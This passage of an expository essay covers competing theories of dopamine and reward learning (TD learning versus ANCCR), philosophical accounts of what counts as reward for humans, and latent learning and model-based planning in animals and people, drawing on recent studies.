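Other tests used a tone that came three seconds before sugar. The dopamine response to the tone appeared well before the mice began to lick in anticipation (day 4 versus day 12 in one animal), although in TD learning the same value should drive both. When the sugar stopped coming, the mice stopped licking, but the tone still produced a dopamine response. That response faded faster when sugar still followed every tone but the experimenters also gave extra sugar at random between trials. The extra sugar left the forward link intact but weakened the backward link, because many rewards now had no tone before them.

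The last three tests examined how TD learning passes value back step by step. Jeong and colleagues saw no gradual shift of the dopamine response from the reward to the cue, although Amo and colleagues had found one in an earlier experiment. When one cue led to a second cue and then to sugar, the responses to both cues rose together at first. In the final test, the team suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their TD simulation predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but every mouse learned the task and developed a dopamine response to the first cue.

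All eleven results agreed with ANCCR and contradicted the TD models in the comparison. How strongly they count against TD learning in general depends on the assumptions of those models. For example, TD learning predicts that extra sugar between trials will have no effect only if the animal assigns no value to the time between trials.

### Extra rewards, with and without a cue

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment around those gaps. They taught mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B led to none. On 40% of trials, nothing happened. They then began giving water on 75% of these blank trials. For one group the extra water came without warning, and for another a new odour, C, came before it.

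In both groups, the chance of water after odour A stayed at 75%, while the chance of water on other trials rose from 0 to 50%. Odour A came before half of the water deliveries in both groups. Yet the mice licked less at odour A only in the group whose extra water came without warning. The dopamine response to odour A fell in both groups, but by less when odour C announced the extra water.

TD learning can explain the difference because the response to a cue depends on the change in value when it appears, γV(s′) − V(s). If water can arrive at any moment between trials, waiting is already valuable, so odour A brings a smaller improvement. If an odour always comes first, a waiting mouse that smells nothing knows that water is at least a few seconds away, so waiting is worth less and odour A brings a larger improvement.

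The predictions of Qian and colleagues' model depended on how it represented the gap between trials. A version with no states for the gap predicted no change in either group, and a version with a perfect clock predicted the same fall in both. The version that best reproduced the result had two states, one for early in the gap and one for late, and the animal grew more confident over time that it was in the late one. The mice's licking supports this version. Mice in the group with unannounced water stopped licking after odour B, which meant no water for a while, and slowly started again as the next trial approached.

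Because researchers can choose states by hand to fit the data, Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks that received only the odours and water and learned from TD errors. The networks reproduced the main results and developed internal states similar to the hand-made ones. ANCCR failed under all roughly 21,000 combinations of settings the team tried. It starts from the backward link between odour and water, which was nearly the same in both groups.

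*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published with the study, interpreted the results as reaffirming that dopamine neurons signal TD errors. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by suggesting that the mice treated odours A and C as partly interchangeable, since both came before the same water. If so, every water delivery in the announced group still followed a familiar kind of cue, which would protect the response to odour A. This is plausible, and the neural networks also came to represent the two odours almost identically, but it adds an assumption to ANCCR after the fact. One test would be to stop giving water after odour C and see whether the response to odour A weakens too.

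### Learning and the time between rewards

ANCCR's best evidence since then concerns how fast animals learn. In Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, thirsty mice heard a brief tone shortly before each drop of sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, about a minute apart, and another had six, ten minutes apart. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the tone and the second needed 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

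Spaced practice is known to work better than cramming, but this effect is extreme. Removing nine of every ten pairings did not detectably change the total time the mice took to learn. The same proportional rule held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds, but not for gaps of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

ANCCR predicts the rule because the animal updates the backward link only when a reward arrives, while it updates its estimates of how often tones and rewards occur all the time. Bayes' rule works properly only if these estimates cover the same stretch of the past. If rewards come a tenth as often, each must count ten times as much for the backward link to cover that stretch. The amount learned per reward is therefore proportional to the interval I between rewards, say kI. A training period of length T contains T/I rewards, so total learning is roughly

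(T/I) × kI = kT

and the interval cancels out.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day with one-minute gaps learned no faster than those given 50, so the small number of daily trials was not the reason. Keeping them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after the trials did not help either. When sugar followed only half the tones, which doubled the time between rewards but not between tones, mice needed 45 rewards to learn instead of about 90. This is the most telling result because it shows that learning depends on the interval between rewards rather than between cues.

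In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, Namboodiri said his team had expected the first experiments to prove the prediction wrong. A TD model can nearly fit the data if its learning rate also grows with the time between rewards, but TD learning doesn't require this, and Burke and colleagues fairly call the change ad hoc. Still, the finding is more direct evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors. It also doesn't explain why announced and unannounced water had different effects on the mice that Qian and colleagues studied.

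### Other things dopamine might teach

In another account, dopamine sets the learning rate. In the update V ← V + αδ, the standard theory identifies dopamine with the error δ. Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington think that it is closer to the learning rate α, and that animals adjust their policy directly without first learning values. They followed mice from the start of training, while most earlier experiments had used animals that already knew the task. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, Coddington notes that dopamine responses to reward remain large even when an animal can largely predict it. A full prediction should reduce the error to nearly zero, whereas a learning rate need only shrink as the animal improves. Dudman compares this to steering a boat, where large corrections near the right course make the boat overshoot.

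Dopamine signals also differ between parts of the brain. In the tail of the striatum, one laboratory recorded dopamine signals that responded to threats but not to rewards and seemed to help mice learn what to avoid. Other researchers have reported that dopamine there signals action prediction errors, the difference between the movement an animal makes and the movement expected in that situation. Such a signal could strengthen a movement just because the animal repeats it, much as Thorndike's law of exercise proposed. In songbirds, Jesse Goldberg's group found that dopamine signalled errors in the bird's own singing.

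Even neurons in the ventral tegmental area, where Schultz and others found the classic signal, vary more than the standard theory suggests. Ben Engelhard recorded them in mice navigating a virtual maze. Some responded to what the mouse saw, others to its movements or to demands of the task. Nathaniel Daw, who had expected a simple prediction error to explain the data, now thinks each neuron computes an error from only some features of the world. If total value is the sum of the values contributed by different features, the total error is the sum of the errors for those features, and the neurons can still signal it together. Dudman objects that this model matches only the general pattern of the data.

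Animals also learn which reward to expect as well as how good it is. Burke and colleagues gave some mice chocolate milk without warning between their sugar trials. These mice should have needed about 27 trials to learn about the tone if the time between rewards of any kind set the pace of learning, and 8.5 if only the time between sugar rewards did. They needed 12, so they mostly kept the two rewards apart. Garr and colleagues found that dopamine in rats was sensitive to changes in the link between a cue and its particular reward. A single value for each state cannot capture this, but Qian and colleagues reproduced the result with versions of their TD model and network.

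### Dopamine ramps

In 2013 researchers reported that dopamine in the striatum can rise gradually as an animal approaches a reward it expects. These ramps are hard to explain as a prediction error, which should disappear once the animal can predict the reward. Some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value itself, since value also rises as the reward gets closer.

An experiment in virtual reality suggests that dopamine does not track value. *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter by a scientist whose group ran the experiment, describes mice that were suddenly "teleported" nearer to or further from a reward as they moved towards it. Dopamine rose briefly after a jump forward and fell briefly after a jump back. If it had tracked value, it would have stayed at the new level.

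An error can still ramp if the brain estimates value in two ways. Suppose the striatum stores values that it learns slowly, while another system works out values quickly from a map of the route to the goal. The quick estimates can help to train the stored ones if they enter only one side of the comparison:

δ = r + γ × (average of the mapped and stored values of the next state) − stored value of the current state

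Early in training the stored values are near zero, but the mapped values rise towards the goal. If γ is 0.9 and the mapped values of the next three places are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, then with stored values at 0 and no reward on the way, the errors are about 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45. The animal can already use its map to run straight to the goal while the striatum is still learning. As the stored values rise towards the mapped values, the errors shrink and the ramp should fade.

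ANCCR attributes ramps to how quickly memory traces fade. Traces should fade faster when events come in quick succession, so moments close to the reward seem more closely tied to it than earlier ones. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues tested this in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, using an eight-second tone whose pitch changed steadily as sugar approached. Dopamine ramped when the gaps between trials averaged 8 seconds but not when they averaged 55. It did not ramp when the gaps were short but the pitch was constant. The effect of the gap also appeared when mice ran down a virtual corridor.

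The two-system explanation does not obviously explain why a longer gap would eliminate the ramp, but it fits an earlier finding that ramps weaken as animals repeat a navigation task. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that this finding does not fit a simple rule based on gaps, and suggest that memory traces may last longer once the animal finds its surroundings predictable. In their own experiment, ramps stayed stable over eight days of training with tones. A longer experiment that varied both the gap and the amount of training could show whether ramps have one cause or two.

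### Can TD models fit anything?

Namboodiri argues in The Transmitter that prediction-error models could "literally fit everything" if researchers can choose the inputs after seeing the data. Jeong and colleagues likewise call the possible sets of states "currently unfalsifiable" because nothing limits what an animal might represent.

The algebra partly supports them. Rearranging the TD equation gives V(s) = r + γV(s′) − δ. If we treat any dopamine recording from a trial as δ and set the value at the end of the trial to zero, we can always work backwards to a set of values that fits the recording, just as an observer can always find a reward that a stone in a field maximises.

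But TD learning also specifies what the values should be, since each must settle at the average future reward from its state. Researchers can still choose the states freely, but the same states have to explain more than one measurement. Qian and colleagues' preferred model passed some checks of this kind, and also fitted the later part of the dopamine response to odour B and the changes when all water stopped. Not every TD model can be made to fit, however. One in which the animal's sense of time becomes less precise after each cue could not fit the main dopamine results under any settings they tried.

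Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme, said his group had repeated the tests from 2022 and could explain most of the data with prediction errors. He thought Jeong and colleagues had refuted particular models but not come close to refuting the whole class. Namboodiri accepted this but replied that no single TD model explains all the results, and that animals cannot use a different algorithm for each paper. He said this before the experiments of 2025 and 2026, but his objection still applies, because nobody has yet shown that one TD model, with one set of states and one learning-rate rule, can account for the eleven tests, the announced water and the effect of spacing together.

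The essay in The Transmitter proposes testing properties that every TD model shares. One is that TD errors depend on changes in value. The teleport experiment tested this property, as did Campbell and colleagues' search for the circuit that computes such changes. The essay's author also notes that dopamine dips further when a likely reward fails to come than when an unlikely one does, and argues that ANCCR needs arbitrary assumptions to match this. Jeong and colleagues had reported that ANCCR could reproduce the teleport results, but the author disagreed after running their code. ANCCR is also fairly flexible, with 12 adjustable parameters by Qian and colleagues' count. The proposal that mice mix up their odours would add more flexibility.

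### What the dispute leaves standing

These researchers agree that animals learn from reward and that dopamine helps them do it. They also agree that closeness in time is not enough for learning, which depends on what else the animal has experienced. Jeong and colleagues object to the TD version of prediction errors, but their own theory includes errors in the estimated rates of events. Samuel Gershman, who defends the standard theory, said he would drop it "on a dime" if the evidence were compelling enough.

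The dispute matters more for what animals learn from reward. In TD learning, an animal uses reward to learn how good each situation is, and the same error can shift its actions towards more reward. In ANCCR, reward prompts the animal to learn what causes what. Knowing that a tone leads to sugar does not make a mouse seek sugar, so the theory also needs an account of how the mouse chooses its actions. Jeong and colleagues leave open whether animals learn about their own actions by the same search for causes. If they do, the dopamine signal would be evidence that brains learn from reward, but weaker evidence that they maximise it. The threat and action signals in the tail of the striatum also limit what dopamine can show about reward, since dopamine there seems to drive learning that does not come from reward.

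## What counts as a reward for a human being

TD learning and ANCCR are both built on the assumption that some events, such as a drop of sugar water, matter to an animal from the start. The TD equation takes the reward r as given. This is reasonable for an artificial agent, because an engineer decides what r will be, but Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nobody does this for an animal. A program learning to play Ms. Pac-Man receives every change in the score through a separate channel, whereas a person playing the game sees only shapes on a screen and has to care about the score before it can be a reward. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace also reach the brain through the ordinary senses, so the brain itself must turn them into rewards. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

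Rewards in life also have lasting effects, whereas a program has no further use for its points once it has learned from them. An animal stores food as fat and a worker saves wages, and these stores change what the next reward is worth. A hamburger is worth little to someone who has just eaten, or to a committed vegetarian. A theorist could treat hunger as part of the agent's surroundings, like the hamburger, but Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to defend for moods and moral attitudes.

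In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) move the boundary between agent and environment inside the animal. One system in the body produces the reward and another learns from it, so the agent in the theory is only part of the animal. According to *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Barto regards such agents as homunculi inside our minds. If so, a learning system in the brain could be working to increase its reward even if the person as a whole has no such aim.

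### Bodily needs

Food, sex and injury are primary reinforcers, which innately reward or punish an animal. A banknote becomes rewarding only because of what it has brought in the past. One theory, prominent since the 1940s, explains many primary reinforcers by the body's needs. On this view, the body has set points for things such as water and temperature, and whatever brings it closer to them is rewarding.

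Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define an animal's drive as its distance from its set points, and reward as the amount by which an outcome shortens that distance:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its drive, measured as the straight-line distance from its set point, is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water cuts the drive to √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food would have brought a reward of only 0.53, because the animal is more thirsty than hungry. The second, third and fourth units of water bring 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. A fifth takes the animal past its set point for water and brings −0.16, which makes it a punishment. Hunger also makes water less rewarding, since an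 equally thirsty animal that was not hungry would get a reward of 1 from the first unit.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, as long as it discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps, then

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

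The animal cannot change its starting drive, D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, its total reward over any period would be the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, and coming close to dying of thirst along the way would not reduce that total. An observer could describe the discounting animal equally well as maximising reward or as protecting its body. We cannot tell from the mathematics which of these, if either, the animal aims at.

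The older theory had trouble explaining why animals will work for saccharin, which has no calories, and why food delivered straight into a vein meets a need but is not rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what food will do for the body before it is digested, and that saccharin makes this estimate wrong. In an experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. However, how much they drank before stopping depended on the total amount of water, regardless of its route. The reward for drinking seems to come from the brain's forecast of what the water will do for the body.

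Needs do not explain everything people find rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield accept that someone who is full may eat another bite of dessert just because they like it.

### Reward functions shaped by evolution

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal finds out how many of its offspring survive too late to learn much from it. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for optimal reward functions, meaning those that give agents who learn from them during their lifetimes the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

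In Singh and colleagues' first simulation, an agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry worked very badly. The best function also punished thirst, giving −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. When the penalty for thirst was too large, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

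In a second simulation, the food was in boxes that the agent had to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes. Agents with this function learned to open the boxes while they were empty, and could get the food as soon as it appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on fitness had to start learning then.

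Primary reinforcers could therefore include exploring and handling things, as well as food and drink. But Singh and colleagues chose what counted as fitness and searched for the best reward functions by brute force. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection. Each simulated agent inherits a reward function from its parent, and the agent's age and energy determine whether it reproduces or dies. Such simulations show which rewards could evolve, but they don't establish which ones did in humans.

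### Wanting and liking

An accidental discovery at McGill University in the early 1950s seemed to support the natural assumption that any innate signals people have must feel good. As *On ‘modified human agents’* recounts, James Olds was passing a weak current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the stimulation. He and Peter Milner then found several brain regions that rats would press a lever to stimulate. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats choose this stimulation over food and water. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles or endured electric shocks to reach the lever, and others that pressed it for 24 hours or more until they collapsed from exhaustion.

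Researchers called these regions pleasure centres, and by the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure. But a rat's pressing shows only that it wants the stimulation. To measure liking separately, Kent Berridge watched rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike the taste after it was paired with illness. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them like it more.

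Studies of people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about rewards. In a study of cocaine users, volunteers could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more, although they said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried the two equally.

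Robinson and Berridge use this separation between wanting and liking to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to drug cues, and the change can last for years. They then want the drug more and more, even if they like it no better. This would explain why some relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop by their thirties or forties, and Robinson and Berridge suggest that the dopamine systems of these people may never have changed in this way.

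The evidence that dopamine plays no part in liking is more mixed than the face studies suggest. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews experiments on how rats lick at a sugar solution. Drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor shorten the bursts of licking, just as diluting the sugar does, which suggests that the rats like the solution less. Shorter bursts could also mean that the rats want it less, since they have to keep licking to get it. In the face studies, the solution was put in the rats' mouths, so those studies isolate liking better, but they concern reactions to tastes, and other pleasures may work differently.

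### From a reward signal to a feeling

Even a liking reaction does not prove that a person feels pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) discusses an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported mood did not change, but those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it. Berridge concludes that people can have positive and negative reactions without being aware of them.

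That makes it harder to know what animals feel. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks science cannot establish whether animals feel anything when they react emotionally, and assumes they do not until someone proves otherwise. Berridge replies that we cannot be certain about the feelings of other adults either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. A rat's lip-licking is better evidence of pleasure than its lever-pressing, because the licking varies with the quality of the taste even when the rat has stopped pursuing rewards. But the reward signal does not reveal the feeling in either case.

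With an artificial agent, the size of the reward reveals even less. The computer scientist Philip Thomas, in *Qualia Optimization*, considers the proposal that a conscious agent would feel better the more reward it received. Suppose an engineer adds 100 to every reward and then subtracts 100 wherever the learning rule uses it:

δ = (r + 100) − 100 + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent learns and behaves exactly as before, but its recorded reward is much higher. Without the subtraction, a bonus at every step might lead the agent to prolong its task. The same trick works for prediction errors. If what an agent feels depends on what it computes, neither its total reward nor its total prediction error can measure how good its experience is. An agent's own words would also be weak evidence of how it feels. Berridge recalls that in the 1970s people confided in ELIZA, a simple program with scripted replies.

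### Innate signals as the reward

In the standard theory, reward is both a simple signal from which the agent learns and what the agent tries to maximize. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that it is hard to find anything in people that fits both descriptions.

Nativists say that reward consists of the innate signals that primary reinforcers trigger. These signals are simple and stable enough to train the brain, but they would be strange goals. If a parent's ultimate aim were to receive them, her child's happiness would matter to her only as a means of getting them. A scientist would want the truth only as a means to food, sex or safety. Nativists can make this less strange by adding to the list of primary reinforcers. Curiosity could be an innate reward, as it was for the agents that opened boxes, and perhaps so could caring for one's young.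 But a scientist who aims at the signal of satisfied curiosity still values a discovery only because it triggers that signal in her brain.

A hypothetical pleasure machine could trigger all of a person's reward signals as strongly as possible for the rest of her life. Manipulating one's own reward signal in this way is called wireheading. If people aimed at the signals, anyone who understood and trusted the machine should want to use it. Someone who refuses because she wants to raise her children, and not just feel as if she were raising them, does not seem confused about her own aims. Rats' eagerness to press the lever does not show that she is confused, because the current may have made them want the stimulation without giving them much pleasure. De Font-Reaulx compares wireheading with compulsive doomscrolling, which people regard as unhealthy and can resist when they reflect.

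These objections apply to the claim that people aim at innate signals, not to the claim that people learn from them. The warmth of embraces may have taught the parent to love her child, but she loves the child rather than the warmth. Relief likewise strengthened the responses of Thorndike's cats, whether or not they were seeking it. Compulsive habits even support nativism as a theory of learning, since a signal that strengthens behaviour automatically could maintain a habit the person wants to break.

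### Acquired goals as the reward

In the second view, people's goals determine what rewards them. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines reward as a signal that measures how well an agent is doing at its current goal. It cites evidence that people can instantly attach value to a previously meaningless outcome, and learn from it, if it fits their goal. Marathon runners' satisfaction with their finish depends on the time they had aimed for. Goals also affect how quickly people choose. When people have to pick the best item, they decide faster among good items than among poor ones, and the reverse is true when they have to pick the worst.

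Juechems and Summerfield take a similar view, extending the idea of set points to careers, money and moral worth. A student who tried to maximise reward would have to compare impossibly many futures. She could instead decide to become a lawyer and then do whatever brings her closer to that. Their evidence includes taxi drivers who tend to go home once they have earned a target sum, even on days when customers are plentiful. In a brain-imaging study, people ran a virtual zoo and were paid according to their number of lions or elephants, whichever was smaller. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice evened out the two numbers, regardless of the total. This shows that the brain can track distance from a goal, but not that people seek balance for its own sake, because evening out the numbers was how they earned money in this game.

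*Goals and the Structure of Experience* argues that goals also determine which situations an agent treats as different. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't.

This view fits love and science well. A parent can want her child to flourish and a mathematician can want to prove a theorem, and neither needs a further reason. It also explains why they might refuse the pleasure machine, which would leave the child no better off and the theorem unproved.

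Compulsive habits are harder to explain as the pursuit of goals. Smokers who choose tobacco less often after smoking their fill seem to be pursuing a goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest that drugs inflate the reward for reaching the goal of getting them, so that the person keeps choosing that goal. But the cocaine users who preferred a dose they believed was a placebo were not satisfying any goal they knew of. Calling their preference a goal would remove most of the difference between a goal and an innate signal.

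Molinaro and Collins think that people choose goals partly by their expected value, which they can learn from experience or infer from the choices of others. Someone might decide to become a doctor for the salary, or because a parent was one. This makes the theory circular, since reward depends on goals and the value of goals depends on reward. Molinaro and Collins accept this and suggest that it may explain how interests deepen over time, but it does not explain how the first goals acquired their value. They trace the value of the salary back to physical comforts and innate set points, which are also the nativists' starting point.

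### Goals that people invent

Games look like the best evidence for the goal-based view. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which children fetched things from a room efficiently when asked to get them, but when asked to do it as a game, they added steps that served no purpose outside the game, such as following patterns on the floor.

Researchers can model such goals as small programs that produce reward, an approach that *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) attributes to Davidson and colleagues (2025). For a child crossing a tiled floor, the program might give 1 for reaching the far wall and 0 if a foot touched a crack. Goals of this kind are easy to combine and modify. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon and avoid injury. She can combine the two into a single goal and work out how to train for it, although she may never have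 been rewarded for pursuing that combination.

Evolution cannot have supplied a separate reward for every such goal. Molinaro and Collins make a similar point about sudoku and races, which are too varied and have too little to do with survival for each to have its own evolved reward. But evolution could have made people enjoy getting better at things. People choose tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible and move on to harder ones as they improve, which suggests that progress is itself rewarding. The pleasure of learning to avoid the cracks in the floor might then be innate, even though the choice of cracks is arbitrary. Invented goals are therefore evidence against a short list of primary reinforcers, but not against every form of nativism.

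### Reward as evidence of value

De Font-Reaulx proposes that the innate signals teach the mind but are not what it is trying to maximise. He treats them as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina.

The TD rule stays the same, except that r becomes a noisy reading of basic value. In the simple case where the agent stores a separate value estimate for each state, the estimates converge on the correct values if the readings are right on average. If the readings are systematically wrong, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food, the estimates will be wrong too. Reflection can then correct the estimates directly. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories,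 without taking a bite.

In this account, a parent's delight in her child is evidence that the child's company and happiness are worth pursuing, and a scientist's excitement is evidence that a problem is worth her time. The pleasure machine would only produce misleading evidence, so a rational person would refuse it. The online discussion *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* applies a similar idea to a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but does not want to hurt them. He could treat his pleasure as a bad guide to what matters.

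Addiction fits less neatly into De Font-Reaulx's account. He compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. But many addicts know where their craving comes from and still give in to it. He can reply that the signals change value estimates before reflection can influence them, which explains why knowledge alone is not enough. The theory would then have to explain when reflection succeeds, and the comparison with an illusion does not do that.

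A deeper problem is that de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind and does not assume that anything in the world corresponds to it. His example is Kurt, who organises his life around holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But if nothing makes an estimate of value correct, it is unclear what the pleasure machine would mislead anyone about. The mathematical version avoids this problem by assuming that the hidden quantity has a true value, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the same holds for people. Still, his view is the only one of the three that explains both how simple reward signals can train the mind and why people might refuse to pursue them.

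### Haas's evaluative mind

In *The Evaluative Mind*, Julia Haas (2023) asks what the brain assigns reward for, and takes no position on how it does so. She argues that the mind constantly rates its perceptions, memories and possible actions as better or worse, and uses these ratings to select among them. Mechanisms in the brain do the rating, without the person having to intend it.

Haas's most striking evidence comes from binocular rivalry. When each eye is shown a different picture, people see the two alternately instead of a mixture. If experimenters link one picture with a reward, people tend to see it first or for longer. If they link one with a punishment, people see more of the other. Haas argues that if reward and punishment merely gave the brain more information about the pictures, people should not see less of the punished one. She also cites findings that people are better at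 remembering to do something later if they will earn money for it, and that patients with Parkinson's disease are worse at such tasks. The second finding is weaker support, because the disease affects much more than the brain's response to reward.

Haas argues that evaluation is widespread and fundamental in the mind, alongside thinking. She considers two stronger claims, that evaluation guides every choice the mind makes and that thought and perception depend on it, but endorses neither. A single exception would refute the first, and she expects that evolution has left some mental capacities that do not rely on evaluation in any interesting way. Her evidence supports a large role for reward in human minds, but it does not show that people aim at reward, since a mechanism can rate a picture as better or worse without the person wanting anything from it.

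## What people and other animals learn without reward

Haas expects some mental capacities to work without evaluation, and learning the layout of a place may be one of them. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats need a food reward to learn a maze. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that animals learn without reward.

### A maze without food

Tolman and Honzik's hungry rats ran a maze with so many doors and curtains that they could never see far ahead. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days and then food from day 11 on. A teaching text, UCF's *Psych in Real Life*, gives their average numbers of wrong turns, which are approximate:

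| Group | Trial 1 | Trial 11 | Trial 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never any food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The third group first found the food at the end of trial 11, so it could not affect their route until trial 12. On that trial, they did as well as rats that had eaten there from the start.

The law of effect does not easily explain such a sudden improvement. The rats had just made about 16 wrong turns on their way to the food, so strengthening whatever they had done would have preserved many of their mistakes. Simple TD learning doesn't explain it either, because one meal raises the value of only the last place before the food. The rats must already have known a good deal about which turns led where. Tolman called such knowledge a cognitive map. Psychologists use the term latent learning for learning that stays hidden until the animal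 has a use for it.

The rats need not have had anything like a bird's-eye view. In Peter Dayan's successor representation, an animal stores how often it can expect to visit each place in the near future, with later visits counted for less. The value of a junction is then

value = sum over places of (expected visits × reward there)

Suppose a wandering rat has learned to expect 0.6 visits to the food box from the left alley and 0.2 from the right. If it then finds a meal worth 1 in the box, the left alley becomes worth 0.6 and the right 0.2, and every other junction in the maze gets a value at the same moment. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that an animal may also draw on memories of particular episodes, using them later for a purpose it did not have at the time.

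The unfed rats, whose errors fell from 30 to 16, may still have had some reward. According to Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning*, the experimenters took them out of the maze when they reached the end, which they may have liked. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, criticises introductory textbooks for claiming that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary and that only a cognitive map can explain them. He is right that the experiments don't prove this. But even if the rats learned the route because reaching the end got them out of the maze, they knew it much better by day 11 than their running showed, so reward mattered more for using the knowledge than for acquiring it. Hidden rewards are easier to exclude in machines, and *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models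 also benefit from exploring without reward.

Tolman's evidence that rats know directions as well as routes is weaker. In 1946, he and two colleagues replaced a familiar roundabout path to food with a fan of new alleys, and most rats took the alley that pointed most directly at the food. Kim notes in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to replicate this.

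Better support for a map comes from recordings in the hippocampus, where some neurons fire when a rat is in a particular place. Simply Psychology describes a 2015 experiment by Wikenheiser and Redish in which brief sequences of this activity represented places ahead of the rat. The sequences reached further ahead when the goal was further away, and they predicted which goal the rat would choose.

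### Planning with a learned model

One of Tolman's critics, Edwin Guthrie, complained that the theory left the rat "buried in thought" at every junction, since a map does not by itself make an animal move. Computer scientists filled this gap with planning. An agent that knows where its actions lead can work out what each is worth:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome × value of the outcome)

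Reinforcement learning that uses such a model is called model-based. Model-free learning, described in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, stores a value for each action and looks it up. This takes little computation, but a model-free agent must experience the consequences of a change in the world before it can adjust, while a model-based agent can adjust as soon as it learns of the change.

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised a task that separates the two in people. On each of 201 trials, 17 volunteers chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to, say, a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, and B did the reverse. On the second screen they made another choice, which could win them money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

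Suppose someone picks A, which leads to the blue screen 30% of the time, and they reach that screen and win. A model-free learner will tend to pick A again, because money followed it. A planner will switch to B, which leads to the blue screen 70% of the time. If the win raises the blue screen's value by 0.2, A gains 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and B gains 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

The volunteers used both strategies. In a model that combined them, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Daw and colleagues had expected activity in the ventral striatum to follow model-free prediction errors alone, but it also reflected planning, more strongly in the people who planned more. If the ventral striatum is the brain's critic, then the critic can use information about how the task is structured.

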